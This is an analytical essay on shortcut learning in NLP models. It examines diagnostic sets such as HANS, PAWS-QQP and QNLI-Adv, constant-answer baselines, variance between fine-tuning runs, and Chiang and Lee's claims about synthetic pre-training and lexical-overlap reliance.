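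The models choose among MNLI's three labels, but HANS has only two, so the researchers counted both "contradiction" and "neutral" as non-entailment.

Four models tested in 2019, including BERT, all did well on MNLI and were nearly perfect on the HANS items where the answer is entailment. On the non-entailment items, most scores were below 10%. BERT got 49% on the template for clauses that follow "if", as in the last row of the table, but 0% on the template that swaps subject and object, as in the example with the doctors and the lawyer.

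Training on similar items raised scores on HANS, as it had on PAWS. Most models did very well after the researchers added 30,000 new items from the same templates to the training data. High scores after such training don't show that a model has learned the intended rule. In another test, the researchers left passive sentences labelled entailment out of the training data but kept those labelled non-entailment. BERT then got 0% on the passives it had not seen, probably because it had learned the new shortcut that a passive premise means non-entailment. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate the general point with a toy dataset of film-review phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can still memorise the word pairs and then misread "not very good".

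### QNLI-Adv: a question paired with itself

Chiang and Lee made a similar test for QNLI by replacing each candidate answer in the evaluation data with a copy of the question. For the question "Where did Jebe die?", the model receives "Where did Jebe die?" twice. The two parts overlap completely, but a question does not answer itself, so the right label is always non-entailment.

QNLI-Adv is easy to build and needs no human judgements, but its items differ from the QNLI training data, where the second part is a sentence from a text and almost never repeats the question word for word. A model may treat an exact copy of the question differently from an ordinary sentence that shares many words with the question but doesn't answer it, and only the ordinary sentences matter in practice. A model could also pass for the wrong reason, for example by answering non-entailment whenever the second part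 ends in a question mark.

Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A model that does well on ordinary QNLI cannot be answering "entailment" to everything, because about half of the items are labelled "not entailment". If it answers "entailment" to nearly every repeated question, something about the repetition must be causing it, and overlap is the obvious candidate.

### What a constant answer scores

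Chiang and Lee measured performance on PAWS-QQP with an F1 score, and F1 can make a model that has learned nothing look moderately successful. Suppose a share *p* of the pairs are paraphrases, and a model answers "paraphrase" every time. It finds every paraphrase, so its recall is 1. A share *p* of its answers are right, so its precision is *p*. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

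With *p* = 0.313, this gives 0.626 / 1.313, or 47.7 on a scale of 100. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier that cannot tell items apart maximizes its expected F1 by answering "yes" to everything, so 47.7 is the highest expected score for such a classifier.

The true baseline may be slightly lower, since 31.3% is the share of paraphrases in all of PAWS-QQP, and the PAWS paper gives no separate figure for the 677 evaluation pairs. The bag-of-words model should call nearly every pair a paraphrase, so its accuracy of 29.0% would be close to *p* for those pairs, which would put the baseline at about 45. Every model that Chiang and Lee tested on PAWS-QQP, including the one pre-trained on English, scored slightly below even this figure.

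The table gives the scores of three models that ignore their input. "Yes" means paraphrase or entailment, depending on the set.

| Set and metric | Always "yes" | Always "no" | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-QQP, F1 | 47.7 | 0 | 38.5 |
| PAWS-QQP, accuracy | 31.3 | 68.7 | 50 |
| HANS, accuracy on all items | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| HANS, accuracy on non-entailment items | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| QNLI-Adv, accuracy | 0 | 100 | 50 |

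On PAWS-QQP, a model that follows the shortcut and one that guesses get nearly the same F1, but their accuracies differ by almost 19 points. The overall HANS score can also make a model that follows a shortcut look like one that guesses. *Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser* (2019) notes that the four models in the original study scored about 50% overall, which is the average of a score near 100% on one label and near 0% on the other. Separate scores for each label avoid this confusion, but the right baseline still depends on how the labels are counted. A model that picks at random among MNLI's three labels would get 67% on the non-entailment items of HANS, because two of the three labels count as correct.

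On a test set where every example has the same correct label, such as QNLI-Adv, a model that always gives the same answer scores either 0 or 100. A score near 50 may mean that the model never learned the task and is guessing, rather than that it is half robust. Chiang and Lee explain one of their own results this way. A model that has learned nothing can therefore look more robust than one that has learned the shortcut.

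The same arithmetic affects MRPC, a standard test. About two thirds of its pairs are paraphrases, according to the counts in *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022), so always answering "paraphrase" gives an F1 of about 80. Chiang and Lee's from-scratch model scored 70.6, and only their English model, at 81.9, was clearly above 80. Pre-training on several of the synthetic datasets raised the score by 7 or 8 points, perhaps only because those models answered "paraphrase" more often.

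### Variation between fine-tuning runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT from the same pre-trained weights on the same MNLI data. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the classifier and the order of the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set, but scores ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS items where the lexical overlap shortcut fails.

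The spread was wider still for individual templates. On subject-object swaps, scores ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. The original HANS study fine-tuned BERT once and reported 0% on these items, the bottom of this range. Other results were stable. On passives where the right answer is non-entailment, no copy scored above 4%, so that failure was not due to chance.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found the same problem across several models and many diagnostic sets, using ten runs per model. Adjusted for set size, scores on a numerical reasoning set varied up to 27 times as much as scores on MNLI.

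They traced the instability to similarity between items. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the model gets item $i$ right and 0 otherwise. For a set of $n$ items, the variance of the accuracy between runs is

$$\text{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_{i}\text{Var}(x_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(x_i, x_j)\right]$$

The first sum comes from each item's own instability, and the second from items that change together. If the items were independent, the second sum would be zero, and a large set would give a steady score. Accuracy on the 1,000 subject-object swaps in HANS averaged 19%, so with independent items its standard deviation between runs would be at most 1.2 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 17 points. These items all come from one template, so a run that gets one right tends to get many others right too, and the set is in effect far fewer than 1,000 separate tests.

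Every item in QNLI-Adv has the same form. Chiang and Lee report one score per model on it, with no measure of the spread between runs, so small differences between their models may mean little. Such omissions are common. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

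McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many settings of the weights fit the MNLI data equally well, so the one a run reaches depends on chance. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this by finding that the copies that did relatively well on overlap items and the copies that failed had settled in separate regions of low error.

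Researchers usually pick the version of a model that does best on standard validation data, which gives them little control over how well it does on diagnostic sets. Zhou and colleagues tracked scores during training and found correlations above 0.95 between standard sets but low correlations between standard and diagnostic sets. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the fine-tuning data, while its accuracy on the diagnostic set HANS kept rising until about the tenth. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that choosing models by ordinary validation accuracy produced models that relied strongly on shortcuts and did poorly wherever the shortcut failed.

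### Whether the benchmarks agree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that benchmarks for reliance on shortcuts often disagree, although they should give similar results if they all measure it. The paper compared published scores for 22 training methods, most of them designed to reduce this reliance, on a group of mainly image benchmarks. The best method on Waterbirds, where a photograph's background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

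Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. A model trained in the ordinary way should do much worse on some groups of items than on others. Different methods should get different scores. And the benchmark should agree most closely with others in which the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty. To measure that difficulty, they train one model normally ($M_{ERM}$) and another with extra weight on the rarer groups ($M_{RW}$), then compare how well the two predict the labels $Y$ from the inputs $X$ in the worst-performing group:

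$$K = \log\frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{RW})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{ERM})}$$

A high *K* means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. Waterbirds met all three requirements. A benchmark based on MNLI met the first two but not the third, because its agreement with other benchmarks was almost unrelated to how similar their *K* values were.

This is weak evidence against MNLI-based tests in general. The researchers computed *K* with BERT for text and a different network for images, and they acknowledge that values from different networks cannot be compared. They also say they are criticizing the use of MNLI for a purpose it was not designed for, and they did not examine HANS, PAWS or QNLI-Adv. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) similarly tests whether, among 56 benchmarks for current AI systems, those that share a label such as "bias" correlate more with each other than with the rest.

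HANS and PAWS-QQP both target word overlap, but Tu and colleagues found that larger models and more pre-training text raised scores on HANS and made little difference on PAWS-QQP. One reason may be that PAWS-QQP is harder. Its sentences average 20.7 words, against 9.2 in HANS, and their grammar is more complex. When they trained models directly on items from each set, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but climbed slowly to around 90% on PAWS-QQP. A low score on PAWS-QQP can therefore reflect the difficulty of the sentences as well as reliance on overlap.

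## How models pre-trained without language score on diagnostic sets

Chiang and Lee fine-tuned six models on the ordinary QQP and QNLI training data, then tested them on PAWS-QQP and QNLI-Adv. The table gives every score they published. The QQP and PAWS-QQP columns show F1 scores, and the other two show accuracy.

| Pre-training data | QQP | PAWS-QQP | QNLI | QNLI-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.6 | 43.0 | 84.5 | 64.8 |
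| None (from scratch) | 77.6 | 43.9 | 62.1 | 0.1 |
| Kannada | 81.8 | 44.0 | 76.8 | 8.6 |
| Bi-gram | 77.2 | 42.7 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
| Nesting Parentheses | 80.9 | 43.0 | 79.4 | 1.0 |
| Shuffle-4 | 79.1 | 42.8 | 71.1 | 1.1 |

The Nesting model shows the largest contrast between QNLI and QNLI-Adv. English pre-training raised QNLI accuracy by 22.4 points over the from-scratch model, and Nesting raised it by 17.3, or 77% as much. On QNLI-Adv, English raised accuracy by 64.7 points and Nesting by 0.9, or about 1% as much. The QNLI evaluation set has about 5,400 items, so the Nesting model got roughly 54 of the copied questions right and the from-scratch model about 5. Shuffle-4 achieved 40% of the English gain on QNLI and almost none on QNLI-Adv.

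Only Nesting and Shuffle-4 represent synthetic data with longer-range dependencies. The paper gives no diagnostic scores for Flat-128, which had the largest average gain on GLUE, or for Shuffle-64.

### PAWS-QQP does not separate the models

All six F1 scores on PAWS-QQP lie between 42.7 and 44.0, slightly below the 45 to 47.7 that a model would get by always answering "paraphrase". If 29% of the evaluation pairs are paraphrases, a model that answered "paraphrase" for a random 83% of the pairs would get an F1 of about 43. The models may have behaved much like that, but only separate scores for each label would show whether they did.

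Chiang and Lee conclude that all the models are equally vulnerable, and suggest that PAWS-QQP has a low discrimination index, so it does little to separate strong models from weak ones. Results from Tu and colleagues, who averaged five runs per model, are consistent with this. Their from-scratch BERT was 40.6% accurate on PAWS-QQP, compared with 36.1% for the same architecture pre-trained on English and 39.5% for the much larger RoBERTa-large. On HANS, the same three models scored 49.9%, 62.5% and 77.1%.

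PAWS-QQP can distinguish between stronger models if the two labels are scored separately. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) fine-tuned several English models on QQP. After six passes through the data, RoBERTa-base correctly rejected 21.9% of the non-paraphrases in PAWS-QQP, and ELECTRA-large rejected 42.0%. Both accepted at least 90% of the true paraphrases.

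On PAWS-QQP, the model pre-trained on English did as badly as the models pre-trained only on integers. The results therefore don't support the idea that synthetic pre-training makes a model less robust than English pre-training does.

### The argument from QNLI-Adv

The case against synthetic pre-training rests on QNLI-Adv. Chiang and Lee reason roughly as follows.

1. Models pre-trained on structured integer sequences do well on ordinary QNLI.
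2. The same models accept nearly every copied question as an answer to itself.
3. They have therefore learned to judge pairs by lexical overlap.
4. The English model resists the copies much better. The Kannada model does not, although Kannada is a human language.
5. The models that fail have not learned the semantics of English, and this makes them less robust.

The Nesting model's result supports the claim about ordinary QNLI. It scored 79.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points across three fine-tuning runs, while guessing would give about 50%. Shuffle-4 scored lower, at 71.1%, but still 9 points above the from-scratch model.

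### From a low score to reliance on overlap

A general tendency to answer "entailment" could also produce low scores on QNLI-Adv, but the ordinary QNLI scores limit how strong that tendency can be. Let $a$ be the share of real answers that a model accepts and $r$ the share of non-answers that it rejects. QNLI has about equal numbers of each, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a + r}{2}, \qquad \text{and, because } a \le 1, \qquad r \ge 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

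The next table compares this minimum with the share of copied questions that each model rejected, which is its QNLI-Adv score.

| Pre-training data | Ordinary non-answers rejected, at least | Copied questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| English | 69.0% | 64.8% |
| Nesting Parentheses | 58.8% | 1.0% |
| Kannada | 53.6% | 8.6% |
| Shuffle-4 | 42.2% | 1.1% |
| None (from scratch) | 24.2% | 0.1% |
| Bi-gram | 19.6% | 53.8% |

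The Nesting model rejects more than half of ordinary non-answers but almost no copies, so a general preference for "entailment" cannot explain why it accepts the copies. Copies differ from ordinary QNLI items in two ways: the second part is a question, and it repeats every word of the first. Nothing in the training data links the form of a question to "entailment", so the word overlap is the remaining explanation. Even the English model accepts copies somewhat more often than ordinary non-answers.

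These results don't show that the models rely only on overlap on ordinary QNLI. The from-scratch model and the Nesting model both accept nearly every copy, yet their QNLI scores differ by 17.3 points. The Nesting model may measure overlap more accurately, for example by giving more weight to rare shared words. Or it may combine overlap with other cues, such as whether a sentence contains a date when the question begins with "when", and stop using them only when the overlap is total.

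Chiang and Lee do not report the score of an overlap-only classifier on QNLI, which would show how well word matching alone can do. That score is hard to predict because Wang and colleagues removed low-overlap pairs when building QNLI, to make overlap a less reliable cue.

### Exact copies and ordinary overlap

QNLI-Adv tests a single, extreme degree of overlap. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) tested the whole range of overlap for natural language inference. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on a similar dataset, SNLI, whose pairs they split into seven groups by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. The table gives BERT's accuracy for four of these groups.

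| Hypothesis words found in the premise | Accuracy when the answer is entailment | Accuracy when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Above 0 to just under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |

At full overlap, BERT wrongly accepted most of the hypotheses that did not follow. When at least one word was new, its accuracy on such pairs rose to 83.0%, and RoBERTa's rose from 17.6% to 92.7%. One pair in the paper changes only "Two men in wheelchairs" to "Two women in wheelchairs". The new word makes the contradiction clear, whereas at full overlap a model often has to rely on word order alone.

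If models fine-tuned on QNLI behave the same way, QNLI-Adv may be a poor test of how they handle real sentences, which rarely repeat a whole question. But BERT had learned what "men" and "women" mean in pre-training, while the Nesting model had to learn every English word from the fine-tuning data. A single new word might therefore not help the Nesting model, and it could still fail on sentences that repeat much less of the question.

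In the bottom row, BERT made the opposite error, rejecting nearly half of the correct hypotheses that shared few words with the premise. A QNLI model that relies on word overlap should likewise reject genuine answers worded differently from the question. QNLI-Adv cannot detect this error because it contains no genuine answers.

There is also evidence that models can treat exact copies as a special case. Zhang and colleagues left some pairs of identical sentences in the PAWS training data, about 8% of the total. They explain that a model trained without these pairs would give identical sentences low similarity scores. How a model handles copies can thus depend on whether its training data included any, and the QNLI training data has almost none.

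### The from-scratch model fails too

The from-scratch model scored 0.1 on QNLI-Adv, lower than any pre-trained model. The labelled QNLI data is therefore enough to produce the shortcut without pre-training, and synthetic pre-training did not remove it. In their abstract, Chiang and Lee accurately describe models pre-trained on artificial data as prone to learn spurious correlations, but the scores are not evidence that these models are more prone than a model with no pre-training.

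QNLI-Adv also cannot show whether synthetic pre-training made the shortcut stronger, because the from-scratch model already scored 0.1 and the score could hardly fall further.

Rajaee and colleagues also traced the bias to fine-tuning, but in BERT, which was pre-trained on English. They first tested it without fine-tuning, by placing a blank between the two sentences and checking whether the model filled it with "yes", "maybe" or "no". On HANS, it got 57.5% of the entailment items and 53.1% of the non-entailment items right, so it barely favoured either label. The scores were 98.3% and 3.3% after fine-tuning on 32 examples, and 99.9% and 0.1% after 128.

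They conclude that the bias does not come from pre-training, but the test before fine-tuning is weaker evidence for this than it looks. BERT scored only 42.0% on MNLI at that stage, compared with about 33% for guessing, and a model that can hardly do a task has little chance to show a bias in it. The speed of the change suggests that pre-training plays some part. A network cannot learn to compare words across two sentences from a few dozen examples, so BERT must already have been able to do so. It then learned from the labelled data which answer to give when the words match.

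In a further experiment, Rajaee and colleagues drew the few training examples evenly from four levels of overlap. This raised accuracy on the non-entailment items from 0.1% to 7.7% with 128 examples per label, and from 1.1% to 35.1% with 64. Balancing the data weakened the bias but did not remove it, and the results varied widely between runs.

### The Bi-gram model is not robust

The Bi-gram model scored 53.8% on QNLI-Adv, far more than the other synthetic models. Chiang and Lee attribute this to guessing, since the model was not much better than chance on ordinary QNLI. Guessing is probably part of the explanation, but it does not account for the from-scratch model, which accepted virtually every copy even though its QNLI score was close to the Bi-gram model's (62.1% versus 59.8%).

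Pre-training on bi-grams may have made it harder to learn the overlap shortcut. Training on bi-gram sequences reinforces attention to the neighbouring token. A model that still attended mainly to neighbours on English text would not detect that a word recurs on the other side of the separator. Chiang and Lee did not test this explanation. If it is right, the kind of synthetic data affects how a model uses overlap, although here the model avoided the shortcut without learning the task.

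One objection is that Flat-2 also requires attention only to neighbouring tokens, and it improved QNLI by 13.7 points. But unlike Bi-gram, Flat-2 teaches a model to find repeated tokens. The paper does not report Flat-2's score on QNLI-Adv, which would help to show whether this objection holds.

The Bi-gram model's QNLI accuracy is 62.1% in the main GLUE results, equal to the from-scratch score, but 59.8% in the robustness results. Each of the other five models has the same QNLI score in both. The 2.3-point difference is larger than the 0.3-point spread Chiang and Lee report between runs, so the 59.8% and the 53.8% may come from a different set of runs.

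### What the English score measures

The comparison between the English model and the others depends on the English model's score of 64.8%, which means it still accepted more than a third of the copied questions. It may have rejected the rest because it detected that they contained no answer. Alternatively, English pre-training may merely have taught it to recognise questions, which would not make it less reliant on overlap in ordinary sentences.

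A score based on a single label can also rise because a model gives that label more often. Bandel and colleagues tested English models on the HANS lexical-overlap items, half of which fit the shortcut and half of which contradict it.

| Model | Passes through the training data | Accuracy when the shortcut works | Accuracy when it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50.5% |
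| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% | 54.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87.4% |

Both models improved greatly on the items where the shortcut fails. But BERT's average hardly changed, so most of its apparent gain came from answering "entailment" less often, while RoBERTa learned to tell the two kinds of item apart. QNLI-Adv would have shown an improvement in both cases. The English model's 84.5% on ordinary QNLI shows that it can distinguish answers from non-answers there, but not that it can do so when the overlap is high.

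The unreported spread between runs matters here too. McCoy and colleagues found scores from 0% to 66% on one HANS template, a range about as wide as the gap between the English model and most of the others on QNLI-Adv. If the 64.8% is an average of three runs, two of them could have scored above 90% and the third close to zero. Zhou and colleagues consider diagnostic sets useful as long as researchers report several runs.

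The low scores are more reliable. Four models with different pre-training, or none, all scored below 9%, which is unlikely to be chance. Chiang and Lee also did not stop fine-tuning too early. Their settings amount to about ten passes through the QNLI training data, and Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on HANS stopped rising at about that point.

Model size may matter more. Bandel and colleagues found that larger English models relied less on overlap, and Chiang and Lee's models have only 41 million parameters. Chiang and Lee report in an appendix that their observations also held in preliminary experiments with a 12-layer model, but they give no scores.

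### What the Kannada model adds

Comparison with the Kannada model helps show whether the English advantage comes from general properties of human language that the integer sequences lack. Kannada text has grammar, topics that run through a passage, and words with meanings. Pre-training on it raised QNLI accuracy to 76.8%, a gain about two thirds as large as the gain from English, but the model rejected only 8.6% of the copies. Pre-training on a human language is therefore not enough to make a model robust on this test, at least with this amount of data. Chiang and Lee infer that a model needs to learn the semantics of the language used in the task.

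The result fits that explanation, but English and Kannada pre-training differ in several other respects.

- *Word identity.* The Kannada model had its own vocabulary, so embeddings trained for Kannada tokens had to serve for unrelated English ones. The English model kept its embeddings. It therefore knew which tokens were question words or verbs, which is partly a matter of grammar.
- *Word order.* Chiang and Lee chose Kannada because its verbs come last. The English model had practised on the same sentence structure that it met in fine-tuning.
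- *Amount of text.* The Kannada corpus had 77.5 million tokens and the English one 118 million.
- *Source.* The English corpus came from Wikipedia, as do the sentences in QNLI. The Kannada corpus came from OSCAR, a collection of web text.

Any of these could contribute to the 56-point gap. The English model's advantage over the Kannada model could be called "semantics", but "familiarity with English" would fit the scores equally well.

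The Kannada model did better than the Nesting model on QNLI-Adv (8.6% against 1.0%), although it did slightly worse on ordinary QNLI. Pre-training on a human language may give a model something that carries over to other languages and makes it rely slightly less on the shortcut. The difference may also be noise, but there are no figures for the spread between runs to check this.

The PAWS-QQP scores are evidence against the semantic explanation. If models relied on overlap mainly because they lacked English semantics, the English model should have done better than the others on PAWS-QQP too, and it did not. PAWS-QQP may plausibly be too hard for a model of this size, but then only one diagnostic set, with one type of item, supports the explanation.

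### Later tests and missing controls

No later study appears to have repeated the QNLI-Adv test. Recent work on synthetic data often reports other kinds of "robustness". In *Logic Before Language* (2026), for example, a model first trained on formal logical derivations kept its accuracy close to that of an ordinary model after losing about a third of its weights. This does not show whether the model follows misleading cues. Zhang and Pavlick did use HANS, but on Llama-2, which had already learned from vast amounts of natural text.

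The most useful control would be a set of real sentences that all share many words with their questions, where some answer the question and others don't. For the question "Who paid the judge?", the candidates could be "The actor paid the judge" and "The judge paid the actor". Both are statements and contain the same words, but only the first answers the question. A model that relies only on overlap would have to give them the same label. Repeating the test at several levels of overlap would show whether the Nesting model fails only on exact copies or whenever a sentence shares many words with the question.

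A simpler control is to pair each question with an unrelated question. If the English model rejects these pairs at about the same rate as the copies, it may be reacting to the form of the second part. If the Nesting model rejects the unrelated questions and accepts the copies, overlap is responsible for the difference.

To test the semantic explanation, researchers could pre-train a model on English and then reassign its embeddings to unrelated English tokens before fine-tuning, as Chiang and Lee did with the integers. The model would have been trained on the same amount and kind of text as the English model, but its embeddings would no longer match the words they were learned for. If it accepted nearly all the copies, as the Kannada model did, the amount and source of the text could not explain the Kannada result. If it still rejected most of them, knowledge of individual English words could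 not explain why the English model does too.

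## Why fine-tuning settles on one feature rather than another

In the original HANS study, BERT got every subject-object swap wrong, although it probably had the information to get them right. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) cite earlier work that recovered who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy. They ask why a fine-tuned model would rely on a weak feature when its representations also contain a better one. They argue that which feature the model relies on depends on how easily it can extract each one after pre-training and how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain against the weak one.

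### How much loss the shortcut leaves

The evidence can be calculated from counts alone. Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce the loss. The loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

In MNLI, about 90% of the pairs with full lexical overlap have the label entailment. A model that uses overlap alone must give all these pairs the same probability of entailment, and the best choice is 0.9. Its average loss on them is then

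$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.33 \text{ nats}$$

A model that guessed between entailment and non-entailment would have a loss of 0.69 on the same pairs, and one that applied the intended rule perfectly would have a loss of zero. The shortcut achieves about half of this possible improvement, so learning the intended rule would reduce the loss on these pairs by only the remaining 0.33 nats per pair.

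At this point, overlap alone can't improve the predictions. In every ten such pairs, nine pull the predicted probability up with a strength of 0.1 each (the gap between 0.9 and 1), and one pulls it down with a strength of 0.9. These pulls cancel, so to reduce the loss further, the model has to find something that separates the one pair from the other nine. It could learn the intended rule, but it could also learn another cue or memorize individual examples.

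The incentive to learn the intended rule also looks small next to the rest of the training data. With McCoy and colleagues' exact counts of 2,158 pairs that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it, the shortcut leaves a loss of 0.34 nats per pair. These pairs make up only 0.6% of the 392,702 training examples, so using the intended rule on them lowers the average training loss by about 0.002 nats per example.

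A second cue would weaken the training signal further. If a model learned to reject the 133 counterexamples that have a negation only in the premise, without making new mistakes, the remaining loss on the overlapping pairs would fall from 0.34 to 0.20 nats.

These figures understate the overall benefit of learning the intended rule, which also helps with pairs that overlap only partly. But a model can do well on many of those pairs by noticing a new or contradictory word, without learning how word order changes who did what. If the remaining incentive to learn the rule is small, that would also help explain why BERT's accuracy on HANS was still rising in Tu and colleagues' experiments long after its accuracy on MNLI had levelled off.

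### Defining extractability and evidence

Lovering and colleagues simplify the problem to a task with two labels and two features. The *target feature*, t, predicts the label perfectly. The *spurious feature*, s, often occurs with t in the training data but does not determine the label. An example can have both features, neither, only t, or only s.

Examples with only s are the counterexamples, and their share of the training data is the *s-only rate*. After training, the researchers measure the model's error on new s-only examples, which a model that relies on s gets wrong.

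They measure extractability by *minimum description length*, or MDL. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have a list of sentences, and the sender wants to transmit a label for each one, such as whether it contains a given feature. They train a classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next ones. A label to which the classifier gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a coin flip costs one bit. For *n* examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the total is

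$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction of a classifier trained on earlier examples only. In practice, the researchers retrain the classifier after blocks of growing size instead of after every label. If the model picks up the feature from a few examples, only the first labels are expensive and MDL is low. If it needs many examples, the cost keeps accumulating.

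The classifier is the pre-trained model with a classification layer on top, and training can change all its weights. MDL therefore measures how quickly fine-tuning can teach the model to detect a feature, which is a stricter test than checking whether the model's vectors contain the information at all.

The ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) measures how easy the target feature is to extract relative to the spurious one. It is above 1 when the target feature is easier to extract and well below 1 when the spurious feature is much easier. Lovering and colleagues predicted that the higher the ratio, the fewer counterexamples a model would need before it used the target feature.

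### The experiment with number sequences

They first tested this on artificial data with a small LSTM without pre-training. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, and they tried four target features.

| Target feature | MDL(s), kilobits | MDL(t), kilobits | MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
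| The first two numbers are equal | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Any two neighbouring numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first number equals the last | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

The training set had 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. The researchers replaced 0% to 50% of these sequences with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but lacked the target feature.

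When the target was "contains a 1", the error fell to zero at an s-only rate of 0.1%, or 200 counterexamples. When the target was "first equals last", the model kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the training data. The other two features fell between these two.

The result supports the prediction, but no ratio falls between 0.002 and 1.259, so it shows only a contrast between very easy and very hard targets. The largest MDL values are also unreliable. Sending 200,000 labels with no classifier would take 200 kilobits, but two of the target features took more than that because the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks and made confident wrong predictions. A second way of measuring "first equals last" gave 607 kilobits instead of 398, though the order of the four features stayed the same.

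### The experiments with English sentences

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned five models to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, which they generated from simple grammars. The target feature was always a rule of English. In one dataset, the verb had to agree with its subject, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". The spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. Changing "wound" to "wounds" would produce a counterexample, because the noun before the verb is still singular but the sentence is ungrammatical.

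Other datasets covered words such as "ever", which normally need a negation or something similar before them, and verbs whose object has moved, as in "I know what you recognized". The spurious features included sentence length, verb tense and the presence of particular words. Each of the 20 datasets had 2,000 training examples before the researchers added counterexamples.

For each dataset and model, they recorded the lowest s-only rate at which the model classified the test sentences almost perfectly. They then checked how well extractability predicted this rate across the 20 datasets. The table gives the rank correlations. A negative number in the first results column means that models needed fewer counterexamples when the target feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one.

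| Model | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | MDL(s) alone | MDL(t) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| LSTM with pre-trained word vectors | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The ratio was the best of the three predictors for every model. When the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious feature, some models used it even when the training data contained no counterexamples and the spurious feature would have worked just as well.

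For RoBERTa and GPT-2, though, the difficulty of the spurious feature alone predicted the result almost as well as the ratio did. These models needed more counterexamples when the spurious feature was easy, but there is little evidence that an easier target feature would have helped them. This matters because pre-training is hoped to help by making the target feature easier to learn.

The account also fits the LSTM, the model with the least pre-training, least well. The LSTM had pre-trained word vectors but no pre-trained layers above them, and it learned only 11 of the 20 target features even without a competing feature. When Lovering and colleagues used average test scores instead of the lowest sufficient s-only rate, they found correlations of 0.79 for BERT and 0.83 for RoBERTa but only 0.14 for the LSTM. A transformer pre-trained on integers may resemble the LSTM more than BERT in this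 respect, because it too starts fine-tuning with little knowledge of English.

Lovering and colleagues state that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. A third property of the features could affect both extractability and use. They suggest testing this by training the model on an intermediate task that makes one feature easier to extract, then fine-tuning it and checking whether it uses a different feature. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), extends the finding to fine-tuning with rewards instead of labels, but does not establish causation either.

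### Simplicity bias

Studies of networks without pre-training come closer to a causal test because researchers can build features of known difficulty into the data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses such data to study *simplicity bias*, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple solutions.

They defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the labels. For the simplest feature, one label has positive values and the other has negative values, so the boundary needs only one piece. For a complex feature, the labels alternate in bands along a line, and separating seven bands takes six pieces.

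When simple and complex features both predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling the simple feature reduced their performance to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect. This held even with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. The networks did learn the complex features when the researchers removed the simple one from the data.

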